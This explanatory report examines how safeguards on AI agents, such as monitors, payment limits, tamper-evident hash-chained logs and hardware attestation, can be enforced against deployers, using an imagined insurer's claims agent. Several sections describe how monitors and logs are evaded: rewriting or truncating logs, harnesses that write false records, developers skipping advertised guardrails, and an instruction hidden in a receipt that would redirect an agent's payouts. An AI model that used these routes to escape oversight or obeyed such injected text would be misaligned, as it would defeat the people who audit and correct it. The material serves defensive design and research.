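The insurer's provider could run the monitor, keep its own log of what the model received and proposed, and restrict the agent to tools the insurer had registered in advance. It could not enforce the remaining safeguard, the payment limit, because the payment system belongs to the insurer, and the provider's log would not show whether a payment went through. Taking on these jobs would also give the provider more access to policyholders' data, and the insurer could escape the checks by switching to another provider.

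Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The company cannot switch off these copies or filter the requests sent to them, because nothing passes through its servers. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but whoever holds the weights can retrain it to comply. A licence may forbid this, but the company would have to discover the breach and go to court. An insurer that uses such a model can still restrict its own staff with managed settings and second approvals, but the model's provider has no technical means of restricting the insurer.

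### Building limits into hardware

Hardware can stop an administrator who has full control of the software. The insurer could keep the digital key that authorises payments inside a protected chip, and set the chip to authorise a payout above 500 dollars only when a claims handler adds a second key. It could write the log to storage that blocks deletion for a fixed number of years. It could keep the list of permitted tools on a device that people can change only in person, with a physical key. Neither an administrator working from home nor a thief with the administrator's password could then alter any of these safeguards alone.

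The monitor is harder to protect this way, because it judges each action in context and needs frequent corrections. A chip can check whether an amount is within a limit, but not whether a claim is honest. It can also help show, through remote attestation, that the approved monitor is running. Hardware limits cover only what passes through the device, so the chip will not stop an employee who can pay claims through the insurer's online banking.

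### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A customer with enough bargaining power can ask a provider to lift its limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US defence department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The two sides were in court over the consequences of the demand for most of 2026.

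On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk.

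The department believed that no supplier should have a veto over the military. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the department's memorandum cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". It also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which made officials doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. It accepted that the department makes military decisions, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier.

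The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used its model. The department's version of Claude had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. Anthropic kept some power over future versions because it trains them.

On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader law. The majority held that a supplier's restrictions can be a supply chain risk whatever the supplier's motive. It reasoned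 that the department needs new versions of Claude and that Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. It also worried that overly constrained models could shut down during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered sabotage and deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same choice. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings before.

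Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Few providers would accept such a loss to keep two restrictions, and Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised these concerns. The insurer has no comparable power, but a provider might remove a filter to keep a large customer. Some requests to loosen limits are reasonable, however. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. A provider that controls a safeguard has to judge such requests, and the public usually cannot see how it decides.

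### The displacement argument

The displacement argument is that locking safeguards can reduce oversight overall. It has four premises: locked safeguards make the approved tool slower, unapproved tools are easy to get, staff switch to them when the approved tool gets in their way, and nobody oversees what they do there. Goyal (2026), in *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure*, makes a similar claim about employers that ban unapproved tools.

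Locking a setting does not slow ordinary work, but the safeguard itself can, and so can waiting for permission to change it. Permission prompts interrupt people, and an automated check that replaces them can save time. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more proposed code changes, although the most productive programmers may have adopted it first. A monitor that keeps halting legitimate claims slows people down, and if it is locked, they can't fix the problem by changing its settings themselves.

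Staff can substitute another AI tool for the approved one on some tasks but not others. A claims handler can paste a letter into a chatbot on a phone, and surveys suggest that roughly a fifth to a third of employees use unapproved AI. But a private chatbot cannot pay a claim, because it has no access to the payment system. The insurer can keep it that way by issuing its agent short-lived credentials for each task, as OpenAI recommends, and never giving them to staff. Programmers have closer substitutes. A developer can avoid Claude Code's managed settings by using the same model through a different tool, where those settings do not apply.

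The evidence that staff switch to other tools when safeguards are locked is indirect. The interviews and surveys show people turning to unapproved tools when approved ones obstruct them, but none of them followed employees before and after their employer locked an agent's safeguards. Whether locking helps depends on how many tasks staff move elsewhere. Suppose the insurer's staff give the agent 900 tasks a week and leave the monitor on for 70% of them, so it reviews 630. If the insurer locks the monitor on and staff take 200 tasks to private chatbots, it reviews the remaining 700. If they take 300, it reviews 600, which is fewer than before the lock.

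Even then the insurer might be safer, because some tasks are more dangerous than others. Private chatbots are generally outside the employer's oversight, as in the last premise, and a handler who uses one may leak a customer's file. But an unmonitored claims agent can handle the same file and also send money to the wrong person. Monitoring every payment could therefore be worthwhile even if the insurer can no longer monitor some letters.

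Employers can also weaken the argument by making the approved tool good enough that staff keep using it. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer like Gusto, used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees and no longer relies on hand-written lists of allowed commands. Anthropic does not report whether staff at either company used fewer outside tools afterwards. OpenAI advises that when a safeguard blocks a task, the people running the agent should be able to see which rule applied and what evidence would justify an exception.

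The displacement argument is therefore a better reason to improve a safeguard before locking it than to leave it unlocked. The insurer could lock the log immediately, since logging slows nobody down. It could also lock the payment limit immediately, since staff cannot pay claims through a private chatbot. It should reduce the monitor's false alarms before locking the monitor.

### Emergency overrides

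A locked safeguard can cause harm. On the night of the storm, a fault in the insurer's monitor might halt every claim while families wait for money to replace spoiled food. An emergency override, often called "break-glass" access after the glass that covers a fire alarm, lets a named person bypass a safeguard for a short time. The system alerts others immediately, and someone reviews the decision afterwards. Using the override as intended is not circumvention, because the organisation has agreed to it in advance.

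OpenAI recommends time-limited permissions over standing ones, and an override should expire automatically. The insurer could let two duty managers together raise the payment limit to 2,000 dollars for 12 hours, after which the system would restore the old limit and notify the risk committee. The developer could use a similar override to switch off the monitor for two hours while looking for a fault. If staff forgot to switch it back on, the monitor would be off for at most two hours, instead of the 90 days in the earlier example. No override should cover the log, because the reviewers will need it to find out what happened.

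Stopping an agent should be easier than loosening its safeguards. At an insurer, for example, one claims handler should be able to halt the agent without a second approval, because a mistaken stop usually causes only delay. OpenAI warns that ending a task does not necessarily invalidate access already passed to another service, so the handler may also need to cancel the agent's credentials. Similarly, a few of Claude Code's managed settings let a developer's own value count if it is stricter than the employer's.

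Staff can also turn an override into a routine way round the safeguard. If the duty managers raise the limit every busy Monday, the insurer has too few staff or the wrong limit, and it should fix that through the normal review. The insurer can expect storms, so it could approve a storm limit in advance and arrange for extra claims handlers. Overrides are harder to arrange when the provider controls the safeguard, because someone there must be available at night with the authority to act. A deployer that cannot wait for the provider would have to agree exceptions in its contract in advance.

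## Records that show when someone has changed them

A record is tamper-evident if altering it leaves a trace that others can detect. The seal on a medicine bottle works this way, since anyone can break it but the next person will notice. Tamper resistance, by contrast, works like a lock. The imagined insurer needs both, because two colleagues acting together can still switch off a locked safeguard. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident record for AI agents. According to the paper, the record would not prevent harmful events but only help later investigators tell whether it had been altered.

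An ordinary log file doesn't show whether someone has changed it. The administrator of the server that holds the insurer's log could delete the line showing that the monitor went off and save the file.

### A chain of three log entries

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data. SHA-256, a common method, produces 32 bytes whether the data is one word or a whole library. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and finding other data with the same hash should be infeasible.

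In a hash chain, the hash of each log entry is calculated from the previous entry's hash and the entry's own text. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software described in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of the previous hash. Here are three entries from the insurer's log, with invented hashes cut to four characters.

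| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:10 Agent pays claim 4811, 320 dollars | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:14 Administrator switches monitor off | 7c1e | b052 |
| 3 | 02:15 Agent pays claim 4812, 480 dollars | b052 | 19da |

Suppose the administrator later changes the second entry to "Administrator inspects monitor". A checking program recalculates the entry's hash and gets e6f3, which does not match the stored b052. If the administrator replaces b052 with e6f3, the second entry looks right again, but the third still gives b052 as the previous hash. To hide the change, the administrator then has to update the third entry and recalculate its hash, and do the same for every entry after it.

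The chain is weak at its end, because nothing follows the last entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports a test in which a log of 10,000 synthetic agent actions was altered at ten positions. The chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, and missed the final entry each time. Someone who removes the last hour of a log leaves a shorter chain in which every link is correct.

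### Proving that one entry is present

An auditor needs every entry in a chain to check it from the beginning. A Merkle tree combines hashes differently, so that an auditor can check one entry without the others. The computer hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash, the root, remains.

With eight entries, the first round of pairing leaves four hashes, the second leaves two and the third leaves the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the insurer gives the auditor that entry and three hashes: the hash of the fourth entry, the joint hash of the first two, and the joint hash of the last four. The auditor combines them in order and checks that the result equals the root. The proof needs one hash for each round. A log of a million entries takes 20 rounds, since 2^20 is 1,048,576, so its proof needs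 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

The insurer could use such a proof to show a policyholder that the record of their refused claim is in the log, without revealing anyone else's claim. *Right to History* (2026) describes a second kind of short proof, which shows that an earlier version of the log is the unaltered beginning of the current one. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses the same structure. Neither proof shows whether the insurer left something out of the log in the first place.

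### Lodging the latest hash with an outsider

Anyone who holds the whole log can quickly rewrite it and recalculate every hash. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built and signed a Merkle tree over 100,000 records in under a tenth of a second on one computer. The insurer's administrator could therefore remove all mention of the disabled monitor and produce a new log with no broken links.

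The remedy is to give the latest hash to somebody the insurer does not control. If the insurer sends it to an outside auditor every midnight, a rewritten version of last week's log will not produce the hash the auditor received. The auditor learns nothing useful about individual claims from a 32-byte hash, so the insurer gives up little privacy.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by creating a second, internally consistent version of a log. Neither the chain nor the Merkle tree exposed any of ten such forgeries, but comparison with externally stored hashes exposed all ten. This result follows almost directly from the mathematics, so the test checks whether their program is correct more than it measures how often companies would catch a forger.

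As the outsider, they used a public blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain and no single company can rewrite. They estimated that recording one hash for every 100 actions would cost $6,885 per 100,000 actions on Ethereum and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. A blockchain is useful when two parties in a dispute never agreed on an outsider they both trust. The researchers accept that parties who have agreed on an auditor may do better with a timestamping service or a transparency log (a public log of hashes from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed). An insurer already has an auditor and a regulator, so it probably does not need a blockchain.

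The interval between hashes matters more, because an administrator can still rewrite anything logged since the last one. If hashes are due at midnight, the administrator has the rest of the day to delete the record of a monitor that went off at 2 a.m. At one action a second, a hash for every 100 actions cuts that time to 100 seconds. The outsider also has to notice when a hash is late, because a deployer can delay it to gain time. If the insurer destroys a log, the hash can only prove that it existed, so the insurer should keep a copy on a server that the same administrator cannot reach.

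### Actions that never reached the log

A hash chain protects only what the software recorded. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) gives an invented example in which an agent's signed and chained log contains three emails and passes every check, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the account.

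Zhao also proves that a log written only by the party under audit cannot establish that the party followed a rule. In a given month, the insurer's agent might make only payments that the rules allow, or it might also make a forbidden payment that the log omits. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads nothing else cannot conclude that every payment followed the rules. The proof assumes that the insurer can omit an entry, which is true of most software that an insurer runs itself. The auditor therefore needs a second record from a source that the insurer's claims team does not control.

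Records that show when someone has changed them are rare. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in every one. They then added a hash chain to one harness and made that harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed its own check in all 28 runs.

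They also found unplanned omissions. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, saved records that looked complete but lacked some of the model's tool calls. When the model sent several calls at once, the harness rejected them, prompted the model to send just one, and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection.

Even careful readers miss many small changes to records. Dai and colleagues copied 115 records, made one small change to each copy, and asked people to identify the altered copies. A majority of three readers flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. The best AI reader flagged about half of the altered copies and 5% of the originals.

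Comparison with a second record worked much better. The researchers placed a separate program between the harness and the model to log every message, and they also logged each process that the agent started. On records the checking rules had never seen, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In an earlier test, it had flagged many clean records because the researchers had not finished listing the text that a harness may legitimately add.

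Their method assumes that whoever runs the second program is honest, so it helps the insurer's board check its developers but does not help a regulator check the insurer. The model provider's copies of the calls can partly solve this, because the insurer cannot edit them, though the provider may not keep them for long. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and each matched their log exactly.

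The provider's copies do not show whether a payment went through, but the insurer's bank has a list of payments. An auditor who compares that list with the agent's log will find any payment with no entry. Wrongful refusals are harder to find this way because they leave no record at the bank, but the policyholder could hold one instead. Beshane's software issues a signed receipt for each decision, and anyone who keeps the receipt can challenge the company to produce the matching entry. *Notarized Agents* (2026) has the service that receives an agent's request sign the receipt instead, but warns that whoever stores the receipts can withhold some of them. Sending each receipt to several independent logs makes withholding it harder, because the operators of all the logs would have to cooperate.

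### Gaps and pauses

Numbering the entries exposes some omissions. If entry 5,012 follows entry 5,010, entry 5,011 has been lost or removed. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating systems of several agents, numbers each monitored channel's entries separately for this reason. But if the administrator pauses logging before an action gets a number, the next entry takes that number and no gap appears.

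The insurer could make pauses in the log visible by writing an entry every minute, even when the agent is idle, and sending the hashes out on a fixed schedule. An hour without entries would then need an explanation. But if the agent made payments by a route the log does not cover, the log would still look normal.

An auditor with several incomplete logs can estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose one log contains 800 of the agent's actions, another contains 900, and 720 appear in both. The second log contains 720 of the first log's 800 actions, or 90%. If it also contains 90% of all the agent's actions, the agent took 900 ÷ 0.9 = 1,000 actions. The two logs contain 980 different actions between them, so about 20 are in neither.

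Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tried a more elaborate version on a working system while repeatedly shutting down the programs that carried the system's log entries. The estimated range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs. He had planned 300 runs, and if the 23 discarded runs are counted as failures, the success rate falls just below his 90% target.

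The method assumes that an action missing from one log is no more likely than others to be missing from the next. In one set of simulations, one record could never show a certain kind of action, and the logs were 20% more likely to lose actions of that kind. The estimated range then contained the true number only 19% of the time, and the error was not visible in the result. An employee who hides particular payments would probably remove them from every log within reach, which breaks the same assumption. The estimate is therefore more useful for finding unreliable equipment than for catching concealment.

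### When a recorded decision is safe from a crash

A logging program can lose entries even if no one has tampered with it. A computer usually holds new data in temporary memory before writing it to a disk, and a crash before the write erases it. If the agent has already paid a claim by then, the payment has no record.

Beshane measured how much waiting for permanent storage slows down a program that checks requests against a policy and records each decision. When the program replied as soon as the entry was in temporary memory, it handled about 27,200 requests a second, with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited for the entry to reach permanent storage, it handled about 242 a second, with a typical delay of 16 milliseconds. Each receipt shows whether the entry was in permanent storage when the program replied, so a customer can tell which promise the company made.

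One method is more than 100 times slower than the other, but this would hardly matter to the insurer. The slower method's delay of 16 milliseconds is too short for a policyholder to notice, and its 242 requests a second amount to about 870,000 an hour, far more than the insurer would receive during any storm.

In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) describes his system for deciding whether an agent may take an action. It returns each decision only after storing it in a hash chain. To test whether this works when equipment fails, he crashed, froze, slowed and disconnected the system's parts in 13 ways while sending about 156,000 requests. Every decision it returned was in the chain.

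Shaw then changed one database setting so that the system answered before the entry was safely on disk. Five crashes erased seven decisions that the system had already returned, at least one in each crash, and every chain still passed its check because the lost entries were the newest. An administrator might choose this setting to speed up the system, though in Shaw's test the gain was modest, from 56 to 70 entries a second for a single writer. He ran everything on one laptop, so the speeds will differ elsewhere, and he did not test power cuts.

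A system that refuses to act without a record will sometimes stop work. When Shaw's database failed, agents on the strict setting could do nothing until it recovered. The product's default is a lenient setting, which lets the action go ahead and notes that no decision exists for it. For payments, the insurer should choose the strict setting, since a claim can usually wait a few minutes. A recorded decision does not prove that the action happened. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests had a recorded decision although the answer never arrived, and another 4,548 answers came too late for the agent to use.

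### How much checking is enough

Evidence deters people only if they expect somebody to look at it. Uber's supervisors rarely looked at the recordings of its test drivers, and a perfect log of the insurer's disabled monitor would be no more useful if nobody read it.

An auditor can check a random sample of the agent's sessions instead of reading all of them. Suppose a fraction *f* of the sessions ran without the monitor, and the auditor picks *n* sessions at random. Each pick has probability 1 − *f* of being a monitored session, so the auditor finds at least one unmonitored session with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

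| Share of sessions without the monitor | 30 sampled | 300 sampled | 3,000 sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The number of sessions an auditor needs to check hardly depends on the size of the log. If 1% of sessions were unmonitored, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the agent ran 50,000 sessions or five million. But the auditor has to draw the sample from the whole period, because 300 sessions from a single day would probably miss a monitor that was off only on the night of the storm. The auditor should also choose the sessions after the insurer has lodged its hashes, so that nobody can alter the chosen ones before they are hashed.

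These figures assume that each record shows whether the monitor was running, but many logs contain less detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes logs that show an agent querying a database but omit the query and the answer. The insurer could include a hash of the agent's current configuration in every entry. A program could check all the sessions for unapproved changes, and people would sample only the agent's decisions. If an auditor has to judge from the text instead and recognises only 37% of the bad sessions, as Dai's readers did with altered records, the 95% chance of finding at least one falls to about 67%.

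Whether detection deters anyone depends on what they stand to gain and lose. Suppose switching off the monitor saves the insurer 10,000 dollars, which it keeps even if caught, and the penalty is 200,000 dollars. The expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the chance of being penalised is above 10,000 ÷ 200,000, or 5%. If 1% of sessions were unmonitored and every discovery led to the full penalty, a sample of six sessions would be enough.

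An audit that samples 300 sessions has a 95% chance of detection, but if the regulator audits only one insurer in 20 each year, the yearly chance of a penalty is 4.75%, and switching off the monitor is profitable. Auditing one in ten would raise the chance to 9.5%, but a smaller penalty would offset this, which might happen if the company cannot afford to pay more. This calculation is also for the insurer as a whole. A director who earns a bonus for short queues and expects the company to pay any fine may not be deterred at all, so penalties for individuals, such as losing the bonus, may matter more.

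### Hungary's online cash registers

Governments have already forced businesses to keep records they cannot secretly alter. In 2013 and 2014, Hungary required shops, restaurants, hotels and some other businesses to install online cash registers. About 100,000 businesses installed almost 200,000 registers, according to *The effect of the introduction of online cash registers on reported turnover* (Lovics, Szőke and colleagues, 2019).

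Each register stores every sale in a memory that does not allow deletion. The memory also records when the register opens, closes or loses power. The register sends this data to the tax authority over a mobile connection, typically every 30 minutes, so a shopkeeper has little time to alter anything.

Lovics and colleagues compared the turnover that businesses reported for tax before and after they installed their first register. Small retailers reported 23% more, and small hotels and restaurants 35.1% more. The increases were smaller for medium-sized businesses, and large retailers showed no significant change. Since a new register should not attract customers, the researchers concluded that the businesses had been hiding sales.

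The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Hungary's economy was recovering at the time, although businesses installed their registers at different dates, which helps separate the effect of the registers from that of the recovery. After filtering, the analysis covered about 16,000 of the 154,000 businesses in these sectors. Hungary's statistical office, using survey data on retail, put the effect at only 2.3%. Lovics and colleagues cite studies that found increases in reported turnover of 5.2% in Sweden and 6.5% in Rwanda, and a review of European tax administrations that found no noticeable rise in revenue from such devices alone. According to *Digitalization against the shadow economy*, the effect on Hungary's tax revenue was smaller than the effect on small businesses' reports because large companies pay most of the value-added tax.

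The study can't separate the effect of the undeletable memory from that of the half-hourly reports or the fear of an inspection. A shopkeeper could still take cash without using the till, but the rise in reported sales suggests that many who had been hiding sales did not switch entirely to this method. Customers may have helped, since they can see whether the shopkeeper rings up a sale, whereas the insurer's policyholders can't see what its agent does in this way.

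Hungary also required three independent experts to certify that no hidden software could run on a register. Such certification is practical for a register that does the same job for years, but the insurer may change its agent's instructions, model or monitor every week. To know what is running, an outsider would need a check that a computer can repeat after every change, such as a statement signed by the hardware.

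## Remote attestation: proving which safeguards are running

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to someone elsewhere which program it is running. The hardware identifies the program and signs a statement about it with a key that the computer's owner cannot copy. The imagined insurer could use this to show an outside auditor that its agent's monitor is running. An administrator who had replaced the monitor with a weaker one could not produce the same statement.

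Software alone can't give this assurance because it would be reporting on itself, like a log that only the insurer writes. "The witness is also the suspect," writes Sokolov (2026) in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*. He compares such a log to the logbook an aircraft's crew keeps, and attestation to a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens.

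### From a program's hash to a signed statement

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer whose contents should be out of reach even for the machine's administrator. Phones use one to check fingerprints, and cloud companies rent them out under the name "confidential computing". *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares the main types. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of an application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a software imitation of a separate computer), which makes it easier to move an existing agent into one. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the chip that runs the AI model. The paper also cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and another 57% were testing it, though for all kinds of work and not only for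 agents.

Suppose the auditor wants to check that the insurer is running the approved monitor.

1. The auditor obtains the monitor's published code, builds the program and calculates its hash, which comes to 4f2a (shortened here to four characters).
2. The insurer's server loads the monitor into the trusted execution environment. The hardware hashes the program as it loads and stores the result, called the measurement, where neither the program nor the administrator can change it.
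3. The auditor sends the server a challenge, a long random number that nobody has used before.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement and the challenge, using a key that stays inside the protected hardware.
5. The auditor checks that the signature traces back to the hardware's maker, that the challenge is the one just sent, and that the measurement is 4f2a.

If the administrator deletes one line of the monitor's code, the measurement changes, perhaps to 91d7, and the last check fails. If they resend yesterday's statement, it contains the wrong challenge. If they forge a statement with the right measurement and challenge, it has no valid signature.

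*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference design from the body that develops internet standards, names the parties. The insurer's server is the attester, the verifier judges the server's statement, and the relying party acts on that judgement. For example, a bank might refuse to deal with a system that fails the check. *RFC 9334* adds that in many cases a device's owner must not be able to extract or modify the signing key. This restriction makes the method useful against a deployer, which usually has complete control of its own machines.

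The challenge proves that the signature is recent, but the measurement may be older. A machine may have measured its software when it started up, weeks before the auditor sent the challenge. The administrator could also pass the check, stop the approved monitor a minute later and start a different program. This is harder to hide if the auditor sends challenges at unpredictable times rather than every Monday.

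A monitor also depends on the software beneath it, so some machines measure, or hash, everything from start-up onwards. Permanent code in the machine hashes the start-up program, which hashes the operating system, which can hash the application. A security chip called a Trusted Platform Module combines these hashes in a register, replacing the old value each time with Hash(old value, new measurement). As in a hash chain, the final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded.

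Sokolov tried this on a software imitation of such a chip. The simulated chip signed a hash of the agent's recorded outcome along with the challenge, so nobody could later attach the signed statement to a different outcome.

| What Sokolov changed | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Attested | The signature, challenge and measurements all matched |
| The hash that stood in for the model | Contested | The signature was valid, but a measurement differed from the expected value |
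| The statement, by reusing an old one | Expired | It did not answer the new challenge |
| The agent's recorded outcome | Rejected | The outcome no longer matched the signed hash |

A contested verdict is more informative than a missing statement because it is positive evidence of a discrepancy. The experiment shows that the steps fit together, but it used an invented record, a stand-in for the model, and an imitation chip that gives no hardware protection.

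### A signed proof for each answer

Attaching a proof to each answer avoids uncertainty about what happened between checks. Jin, Duan and colleagues built a system that does this, described in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). The system is designed for cases where a developer advertises a guardrail (an automated safeguard on what an agent receives, does or produces) but skips or weakens it. Users cannot easily check for this, because developers keep their agents' instructions secret.

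The developer puts a public guardrail inside a public wrapper program. The trusted execution environment loads and measures the wrapper before the developer's private agent is added, so the agent does not affect the measurement. In the researchers' version, the agent can reach a language model only through the wrapper, which applies the guardrail to the inputs, tool calls and outputs that pass through it.

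For a question *x* and an answer *r*, the wrapper calculates *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*). The hardware signs *d* and *m*, the wrapper's measurement. The user can calculate *m* from the public code and *d* from the conversation, and compare both with the signed values. If they match, the public guardrail ran when the agent produced this answer to this question. The user learns nothing about the agent's private instructions from this check.

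Jin and colleagues tested the system on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's trusted execution environment. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed statement in 100 and the agent's answer in 100. The checks detected every change. The results show that the program works as designed, but none of the trials tested whether a developer could trick the guardrail while leaving it intact.

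| Step | Ordinary server | Trusted execution environment | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Answer in the content test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Answer in the fact-checking test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |
| Creating the proof | None | 98 ms | |
| Checking the proof | None | 5 ms | |

Jin and colleagues put the average increase in delay at 34%, which a policyholder waiting for a decision would not notice. The server cost 18.5 times as much, at 19.2 cents an hour compared with 1.04 cents, mainly because the protected area must hold the whole system in memory, which requires a larger machine. Excluding the AI model, the bill for one server running all year rises from about $90 to about $1,700, less than an insurer would spend on a week of an administrator's time.

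The content filter was Llama Guard 3, a separate AI model that the wrapper reached through an outside company, so the proof shows that the wrapper requested the filter's verdict but not which model the company ran. Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust such services. An insurer could avoid relying on the outside company by running the filter inside the protected area, but would need more powerful hardware.

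The version they built for the messaging service Telegram also left the question out of the hash. A dishonest developer could present a genuine answer such as "No", with its proof, as the reply to a different question. A user who checked only the signature and the hashes would not notice.

In their example conversation, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token. The agent advises against it and adds a summary of its attestation, including the line "tee_verified: true". Any chatbot could write that line. The actual evidence is a signed document of more than 6,000 characters, which the user has to request and then check with separate software.

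### Attesting what the agent does

An agent can run exactly the approved code and still cause harm. An attacker might hide an instruction in a receipt that tells the insurer's agent to send the payout to another account. If the agent obeyed, its attestation would remain valid, because nobody had altered the program.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes attesting an agent's behaviour. Its system, AEGIS, is for agents on shared supercomputers, where an agent inherits all of its user's access rights and may read files that strangers have planted. Each agent gets a profile of what its job requires: which files it may read, which network addresses and tools it may use, how much data it may send, and whether it may share data with other agents. A person can write the profile or start from a template, or an AI model can draft it from a description of the task. AEGIS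 signs the profile and ties it to the job so an attacker cannot substitute a looser one.

A probe in the operating system records the files the agent opens, the connections it makes and the programs it starts. Every second, the machine sends a signed bundle of this evidence to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also checks evidence from different agents together, because one agent might leave data in a shared folder for another to smuggle out. AEGIS can slow the agent down, cut off its access to shared files, suspend it, or end the job and cancel its credentials, depending on how serious the violation is.

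Li and colleagues staged four kinds of attack, three times each, on a real machine. AEGIS detected all of them, typically half a second after they began. By then the agent had typically sent 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack. That is very little scientific data, but enough for a password or an instruction to pay a claim.

In a simulation of the same attacks, none of the four simpler defences the researchers tested caught more than two. However, the researchers designed both the attacks and the detector. Removing any one of four specialised checks let exactly one attack through, so the checks closely matched the attacks. Another kind of attack might get past them. AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 legitimate actions, but even if those actions were a random sample of real work, that result would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

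AEGIS detects a violation only after it has begun, and it misses any harmful action that the profile allows. It also relies on the operating system being uncompromised and the site's own administrators being honest. At the insurer, it could catch a hijacked agent that contacted a stranger's server, but an administrator could loosen the profile or switch off the probe.

| | Proof-of-Guardrail | AEGIS |
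|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Whether the public guardrail ran when the agent produced an answer | Whether the agent's actions fit its authorised job |
| Whom it guards against | A developer who removes or weakens the guardrail | An attacker who takes control of an approved agent |
| What it can miss | Harm that the guardrail fails to recognise | Harm that the profile permits |
| Whom the verifier must trust | The hardware maker or cloud company | The administrators of the site |

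A company can combine the two approaches by attesting the program that supervises the agent. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind called Omega. It runs agents at the lowest of three privilege levels inside a protected virtual machine. A supervisor at a higher level checks every tool call and every message between agents against a policy, and the hardware prevents the agents from altering the supervisor. The attestation covers the agent, its model and any add-ons to the model. Omega puts many agents in one protected virtual machine because starting a separate one for each would take about 18 seconds per agent.

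Omega would suit the insurer better than a content filter, because its policies govern actions as well as text. An auditor could confirm that an approved supervisor stood between the claims agent and the payment system. But the auditor would also need to know which policy the supervisor was applying, because even an approved supervisor could be running a policy that allowed every payment.

### From "attested" to "overseen"

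A company with valid attestations might tell the public that its agent is under oversight. The attestations support that claim only if the signing key is safe, the expected hash belongs to a sound program, the guardrail catches what matters, and every consequential action passes through it.

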